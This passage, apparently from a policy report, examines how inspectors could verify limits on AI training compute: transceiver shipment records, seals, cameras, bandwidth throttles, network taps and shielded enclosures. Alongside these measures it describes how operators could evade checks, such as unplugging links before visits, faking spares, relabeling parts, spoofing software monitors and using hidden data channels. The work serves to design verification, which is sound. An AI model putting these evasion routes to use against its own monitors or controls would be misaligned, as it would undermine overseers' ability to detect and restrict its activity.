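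The market is also large and changing quickly. Patel and colleagues calculate that a cluster of about 18,000 GB300 chips with a two-layer InfiniBand network needs 46,080 transceivers, or 2.5 per chip. TrendForce's *Google's High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* (2026) estimates that modules of 800 Gb/s and above will account for over 60% of global transceiver shipments by 2026, up from 19.5% in 2024. Market research firms sell more detailed figures on units and market shares, but an agreement would need the manufacturers' own records.

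These figures mean that an order for fast transceivers is no longer unusual. As operators upgrade, older 400 Gb/s modules, which would still be fast enough for a hidden link, are also likely to become cheaper and more common on the resale market. If an operator bought them secondhand for cash, no supplier's record would connect them to the site.

Industry standards make transceivers interchangeable. Patel and colleagues note that customers can generally choose a transceiver supplier independently of the company that made their switches or servers, so inspectors can't get a complete list of transceivers from the switch maker. An operator could also avoid appearing in one manufacturer's records by buying from another.

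China's Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest makers of optical transceivers and major suppliers to AI data centers, so their shipment records would probably cover many of the modules in a typical hall. Inspectors would have no reliable access to those records without China's cooperation. Even if China cooperated, smaller manufacturers in countries outside the agreement could supply the few hundred modules that a chain needs.

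Co-packaged optics would make the accounts simpler. A switch with built-in optics is one expensive item with one serial number that replaces dozens of cheap plug-in modules. In Meta's data, built-in optics also ran about five times longer between failures than plug-in modules, so there would be fewer repairs to explain. But an extra link between two such switches needs only a fiber, so it would not show up in the balance.

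### US restrictions on Chinese transceivers

US policy could change who makes the transceivers and who holds the shipment records. In early August 2026, Reuters reported that the US government was preparing to restrict Chinese data-center equipment (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, Gulf Times, 2026). According to *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (China Economic Review, 2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was working on an import ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service.

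As of August 2026 the measure was a draft. It would take effect on publication, which officials hoped would happen by the end of the year, but the FCC could still change or drop it. Hendel and Desrochers (2026) report in *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* that industry officials were anxious about how much it would cover. In *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers*, Liu (2026) names Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink among the companies at risk.

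The draft is unrelated to checking whether a cluster is used for training. A ban on new models would leave existing modules in place. It might lead importers to keep better records of where transceivers come from, but it could also encourage people to disguise their origin. Stan (2026), in *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres*, warns that resellers, relabeled parts and subsidiaries routinely undercut such bans. Relabeling would especially complicate a material balance, because a module's serial number might no longer appear in its maker's records.

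A lasting split in the market could cause a bigger problem for an agreement between the United States and China. Supplier records are most convincing when the inspected government does not control the supplier. If American data centers bought only from American and allied companies, and Chinese data centers only from Chinese ones, each government would have more influence over the records used to check its compliance.

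### What has happened with chip tracking

Nobody appears to have tried to match transceivers to shipment records for an AI agreement, but the United States has spent several years tracking AI chips for its export controls. The results are not encouraging for a system based on sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers sent China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, even though chips are more valuable than transceivers and come from fewer companies.

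The route from factory to user is part of the reason. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tells Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, looks for diversion through trade and license data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it has the goods and is using them as promised.

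The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed creating a fuller record by having companies notify BIS whenever they export, reexport or transfer ownership of a controlled chip. A similar rule for transceivers would create at least 2.5 times as many entries for hardware worth far less, and small resellers would have to file many of them.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the old alternative of having employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. It calls this expensive and open to abuse.

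CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways to check where a chip is after its sale. It favors a ping-based system, in which trusted servers send a signal to the chip and estimate its distance from how long the reply takes. Inspectors would then follow up suspicious results in person. The report also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times.

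CSET assessed whether five types of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inventory software, video inspections and mailing chips in for examination did not meet the security criterion. In more than 10 million scenarios that CSET simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks.

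A ping-based system would not work for transceivers, because a transceiver doesn't have its own network address and can't prove its identity to a distant server. Any reply would come from the switch or server it is plugged into. That leaves only physical inspection, the less cost-effective of the two methods that CSET found good enough.

Ping-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Transceivers would present the same problem. The paper suggests using ping-based checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. It also recommends that exporters search company filings for hidden owners. The same search would help inspectors find subsidiaries that might be buying transceivers on an operator's behalf.

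Supplier audits can provide more evidence, because a manufacturer can visit its customer to check whether the equipment is where the records place it. But the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 server-export case in which prosecutors alleged that the defendants had shown a manufacturer's auditors non-working replicas.

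Replicas would be less useful for replacing transceivers in service, because a dummy module cannot carry data and the link would be down. Spares are easier to fake. A box of 230 correctly labeled modules could contain 160 real ones and 70 empty cases, and a count of the labels would still match the suppliers' records. Inspectors should choose some of the spares at random, plug them into a test switch and check that they work at full speed. In this example, a sample of ten would have about a 98% chance of including at least one fake.

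## What can a clean inspection miss, and what would cover the gap?

Even if inspectors check every pod in a hall and find no forbidden cable, the operator could join the pods a week later, train a model over links that the agreement permits, or send data by a route that does not look like a cable. More careful tracing would not solve any of these problems. The inspectors would need a record of what happens between visits and some evidence besides the cables.

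### Cables that move after the visit

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken, authentic record of an item since its last check. Bean, Blair and Pickett explain in *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions* that confidence is highest at the moment of a check and falls over time. Another check restores it, while an equipment failure cuts it sharply. If confidence falls below a certain level, inspectors have to verify everything again.

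Bean and colleagues decide how often to inspect using a rule from digital recording, which is to sample at least twice in the time a change takes. If a state needed twelve months to divert enough fuel for a bomb, inspectors would come at least every six months. For a four-month training run on 100 linked pods, the same rule would require a visit at least every two months.

The rule works less well for cables. Diverted fuel stays missing, so a late check can still reveal the shortage, but a removed cable leaves no trace, and a training run can save its progress, stop and resume later. An operator who knew the inspection dates could unplug the links before each visit and lose only a few days of training. At two minutes per cable, one technician could remove the 32 cables that join a ring of 32 pods in about an hour.

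Visits therefore have to be unannounced, and even an hour's delay at the gate could be too long. The agreement could set a short maximum time between the inspectors' arrival and their first view of the pod boundaries. Seals and cameras at the boundaries would make a delay less useful to a cheating operator.

### What seals and cameras can record

A seal shows that someone has opened a door or cover, but it does not prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's COBRA seal has a multi-core fiber-optic cable whose ends close inside a small body. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shining through the cable makes a unique pattern. Inspectors photograph the pattern and compare it with a new photograph on their next visit.

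Inspectors could pass a seal's cable through a locked cover over a switch's empty ports. In the layout with 36 pods of 128 chips, each leaf switch has 16 empty ports, so 36 covers and 36 seals would be enough. The layout with 64 pods of 72 chips leaves 4,608 empty ports. Sealing each of those separately would take more than twice the roughly 2,000 COBRA seals that the IAEA deploys in a year.

A COBRA seal reveals tampering only when somebody examines it. The IAEA also uses electronic seals that inspectors can check remotely and that link to video systems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a seal that tests itself every millisecond and reports every few seconds, while an inspector looks at it once a month.

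Cameras can cover places where people have to work. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes cameras and radiation detectors that record long operations, such as refueling a reactor, which can take weeks, so that inspectors do not have to stay. The equipment sends its data securely to the IAEA or stores it for inspectors to review on site. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* includes a portable camera that can run for months without new batteries, so it would not need the operator's power supply.

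A camera aimed at the gap between two pods could show someone pulling a cable across, without needing a view of any screens. It probably could not show which socket a technician used in a crowded rack. An operator would probably object to live video leaving the building, so the parties might keep the recordings on site in a box that both lock.

Equipment failures are a common weakness. The IAEA warned in an early volume of its bulletin that when an instrument fails, essential information can be missing unless a duplicate is running. Bean and colleagues describe an IAEA practice under which a two-device system gives an acceptable result only if both devices work. They suggest instead taking a weighted average of the confidence each device provides. If a seal and a camera have equal weight and each provides 90% confidence, losing the camera would cut the total to 45%, not to zero. They call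 this a simplification, partly because two devices can fail for the same reason.

Each pod in a data center should be monitored separately, so that a camera failure affecting one pod doesn't require inspectors to retrace the cables in all of them. Retracing the server cables of one 128-chip pod with light would take about 43 inspector-hours, while retracing those of all 36 pods in the hall would take a team of ten about 26 working days.

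A party that controls the building can also defeat a seal that works well elsewhere. In a critique published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organization, specialists warn against uncritically using domestic security equipment to monitor treaties. They cite the IAEA's metal cup seal, which began as a product for domestic use in the United States. A company's own seals mostly protect its property from outsiders or dishonest staff. Under an AI agreement, the suspect would be the operator, possibly helped by a government, and it could practice on copies of the seal for as long as it liked.

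Finally, seals and cameras work only while a government allows them. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009, and outsiders then had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech. Removing a seal openly at least warns the other party. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* traces how IAEA seals became evidence about Iran's intentions in the dispute that reached the UN Security Council in 2006. A broken seal shows that someone gained access, but the parties may still disagree about why.

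### Repairs and change logs

Ordinary maintenance would break many badly placed seals. The hall with 36 isolated pods has 6,912 transceivers. At Meta's overall failure rate of 1.6% a year, technicians would replace about 110 of them a year, or roughly two a week, in addition to servers and other parts. If every rack door had a seal, breaks from routine repairs could easily hide a suspicious one. Inspectors should seal things that technicians rarely need to touch, such as empty ports, unused fiber and the case of a throttle.

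For everything else, the operator would keep a change log with the time of each repair, the port, and the serial numbers of the old and new parts. Inspectors would compare the log with the video. The operator would have to explain any work at a pod boundary that appears in the video but not in the log, and any log entry for a time when the video shows nobody there. Inspectors would also retrace the cables the log lists as changed and a random sample of the others. For a year's 110 transceiver repairs, this would take about 37 inspector-hours.

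This system suits a hall in steady service. During a major upgrade, technicians might move thousands of cables in a few weeks, and the log would become too long to check afterward. Inspectors would probably have to stay on site, as during construction, and then make a new baseline.

ESARDA (2008), the European association for nuclear safeguards research, argues that well-applied seals and surveillance can make inspections more cost-effective and possibly less intrusive. Operators of AI data centers might accept them for the same reason, since inspectors would not have to unplug cables behind intact seals.

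### What the cables cannot show

Inspectors can tell from the cabling how much data a link can carry, but not whether the data is users' questions or training updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that an interconnect limit cannot distinguish inference with one model from inference with another. If an agreement allowed only approved models, a pod running a banned model would pass the inspection.

Data can also travel without a network cable. MIRI surveys the published research on radio, sound, power lines and cooling systems as possible hidden channels. The fastest laboratory result in the survey is about 17 Mb/s over a few centimeters. The low-communication version of the Llama run needs about 105 Mb/s in each direction for each pod, so a hidden channel looks like a poor substitute for a cable. But 17 Mb/s is 17 times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The parties would have to worry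 more about hidden channels if they set a low limit.

MIRI considers a few kilobits per second tolerable in these channels, rather than trying to eliminate them completely. At 5 kb/s, sending a model with 70 billion parameters out of the building would take more than three years, and sending one full set of Llama's gradients would take about 41 years.

### Throttling devices

A throttle at each pod boundary would keep limiting traffic between visits, but the existing versions are early prototypes or designs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install software monitors and limiters like theirs in a couple of person-weeks, but they call their own version "trivially spoofable" because the operator controls the computers that measure and report the traffic. Their monitor also took readings only every 15 seconds and could miss a short burst, so they added an alarm that goes off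 when traffic exceeds 2 GB in an hour.

In 2026, the engineering company Amodo built a hardware-based prototype that, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, limits the bandwidth of each server tray with a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. They consider its success further evidence that interconnect limits can work, but they report no speeds and no attempts to defeat it.

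Limiting each tray would suit an NVL72 rack because its 72 chips could still work together over the copper links between trays, which do not pass through the DPU. It would cause problems for servers that rely on the scale-out network to share one copy of a model. Any other network cards in a tray would also need a limit, or their sockets would have to stay empty. Inspectors could check for empty sockets, but they could not tell from the outside whether a DPU was running the agreed program.

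Lucid Computing suggests that each party build its own throttle and that the parties install the two in series. Traffic could then go no faster than the slower device allowed, so each party would need to trust only its own. The operator could encrypt the data first to keep the other party's device from reading it.

The cap also has to allow the traffic that real services send. Cankaya calculates that common software wraps each output token in about 250 bytes of formatting. A unit of 256 H100 chips generating 385,000 tokens per second would therefore send 0.77 Gb/s. A pod half that size would send about 385 Mb/s, which is under Lucid Computing's limit of 1 Gb/s but 385 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. To meet the lower limit, the operator would have to send bare tokens and add the formatting outside the pod.

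Lucid Computing's design would require a bigger change. A pod could only receive requests and return answers, so any web searches or programs the model called would have to run elsewhere. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. It had not yet built the system or tested it against attacks when it published the design. It calculates that the design would slow illegal training at least 350-fold, but that the slowdown shrinks in proportion as the bandwidth cap rises. At 10 Gb/s, the minimum would fall to 35-fold.

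### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it, so it can provide evidence about how the operator uses a permitted connection. In Cankaya's design, the tap converts the copied data into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data changes. The inspector receives only the hashes and the times, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must put the matching data into a secure facility, where computers rerun the work and compare it with the operator's declaration.

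Taps are cheapest at the building edge, because much less data leaves a data center than moves inside it. Cankaya scales the 0.77 Gb/s estimate up to a site with 200,000 chips and gets about 600 Gb/s, then multiplies this by 100 in case other traffic is much heavier. Handling 60,000 Gb/s would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, totaling $885,000. That is just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1. The total covers only materials, not development, installation, guards or the secure facility.

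*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at the edge of the building that hashes traffic and alters its timing and technical headers, where an operator could hide messages. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were. The gateway would make it harder to send out the results of secret training unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the training.

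Taps inside the building could provide more direct evidence. Taps on the storage network would record when an operator loaded or saved a model, which could expose the frequent model updates of reinforcement learning. Cankaya estimates that full coverage would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the cost of the data center. If the storage network had no suitable single-mode fiber, new transceivers would add about $40,000 per 256-chip unit, or another 0.3%.

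The network that joins the AI chips carries far too much data to record in full. Cankaya proposes putting a passive splitter on every fiber between units and using an optical circuit switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would require about $25,000 of equipment for a $12 million unit, or 0.2% of the unit's value. Adding taps at lower levels of the network would raise that to as much as 1.5%, partly because some links would need new transceivers. For a site as expensive as Colossus 1, the equipment would cost about $19 million to $140 million.

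The splitters might also cause failures, because each one takes light away from the working link. Cankaya points to measurements from Meta's data centers in which some links already received very weak signals. Even a loss of half a decibel would noticeably increase the number of failures. Splitting light is impractical on much of the multimode fiber in use and on the two-way fibers in Google's pods, and it is impossible on copper. Cankaya expects copper taps to need custom hardware, help from manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. As copper networks grow, the splitters will miss more of the traffic.

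### Shielded enclosures and teardowns

MIRI proposes a metal enclosure around each group of eight NVL72 racks to block hidden channels, with sensors, jamming equipment and filters on the power cables. The materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per enclosure, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the eight racks at $4 million each. This estimate assumes mass production for worldwide use, and its largest uncertainty is the cost of the power filters. MIRI based the design on three weeks of research and recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

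Eight racks hold 576 chips, so the enclosure would not by itself separate pods of 72 or 128 chips. MIRI therefore adds metal sheets between the racks. Inspectors would still have to check for cables inside the enclosure.

When inspectors open a sample of the servers, X-rays could reveal components that differ from a known design, but MIRI is unsure whether even a complete teardown would favor the inspector over a government that had hidden something well.

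Destroying whole racks would also be very expensive. Ten racks would cost about $40 million, more than the enclosures for 260 groups would cost at MIRI's highest estimate. If one rack in ten hid a device and a teardown always found it, ten random teardowns would have a 65% chance of exposing at least one. If only one rack in 100 did, the chance would be about 10%. Inspectors would do better to take apart cheaper components that would be good hiding places.

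| Measure | Published cost | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the building edge | under 0.01% of the data center | materials only, with 100 times the expected traffic |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% of the data center | suitable fiber already in place |
| Taps on optical links between AI chips | 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center | random sampling; the cost depends on the network level |
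| Shielded enclosures | 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks | mass production, without guards or teardowns |

### Physical limits or traffic evidence

Scher and Thiergart consider physical checks of an interconnect limit highly feasible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that the rule is easy to explain to people without technical training, which could help build political support.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects measures such as a model's total training computation, or the share of chips doing training, to be too coarse to stop secret development or use of AI. An agreement might allow only approved models, ban certain uses, or require models to reason in text that people can follow. An operator could break any of these rules without changing a pod's cabling. Cankaya therefore wants much more detailed evidence that identifies each run of a model, but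 asks readers whether this attempts too much.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more skeptical about simple limits, arguing that training would hardly slow without three further measures: frequent memory wipes, reliable proof of what a machine's memory holds, and highly accurate rerunning of outputs. With all three, training would probably slow given current algorithms. But according to the essay, there is no fundamental reason why any of these measures would have to work if AI systems were rapidly inventing new algorithms.

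Lucid Computing accepts that combining taps with rerunning can give stronger guarantees than a throttle, but considers the combination harder to deploy. Unlike a throttle, it would require the parties to build secure facilities that could handle secret models and users' data, and small numerical differences can make an honest rerun fail to match the original.

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what an agreement would ban. A bandwidth limit could be enough for a ban on training models much larger than today's, if low-communication training methods do not improve too much, but it cannot enforce a list of approved models or uses. Traffic evidence could cover both kinds of rule, but it depends on equipment and methods that nobody has tested together at scale. The parties could use both approaches, and Lucid Computing presents its throttle as a first phase before taps and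 rerunning.

A forbidden cable would also be easier for the parties to interpret than a hash that fails to match. Both parties can look at the cable and follow it to its other end. Cankaya points out that a hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software fault or a random error in memory.

### Inspecting a data center with taps

Inspectors would still need to check the cabling if taps were installed, because a tap can't record traffic on a cable that bypasses it. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring forces all traffic through their gateway, but their design doesn't include that monitoring. For the broader system, Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter, the equipment they touch and the cabling of the taps. Inspectors would also make random checks of seals, optical parts and the origin of devices.

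If taps were only at the building edge, inspectors would have far fewer cables to trace. Cankaya's high estimate of 60,000 Gb/s corresponds to 150 links at 400 Gb/s. Tracing them all with light would take about 50 inspector-hours, or less than a day for a team of ten. Showing that no other link existed would be harder. Inspectors would have to search the outer walls, underground ducts and telecom rooms, and check even the cables that the operator described as disused. A single overlooked 1 Gb/s cable could carry a model of Llama's size out of the building in 1.8 hours.

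If the agreement also required taps between pods, inspectors would have to confirm that every fiber crossing a boundary had its declared splitter and that there were no others. They would still need to examine the exposed faces of the switch trays in NVL72 racks, because optical taps cannot record the copper traffic there. A physical check may be the only independent evidence that the copper network ends at the rack.
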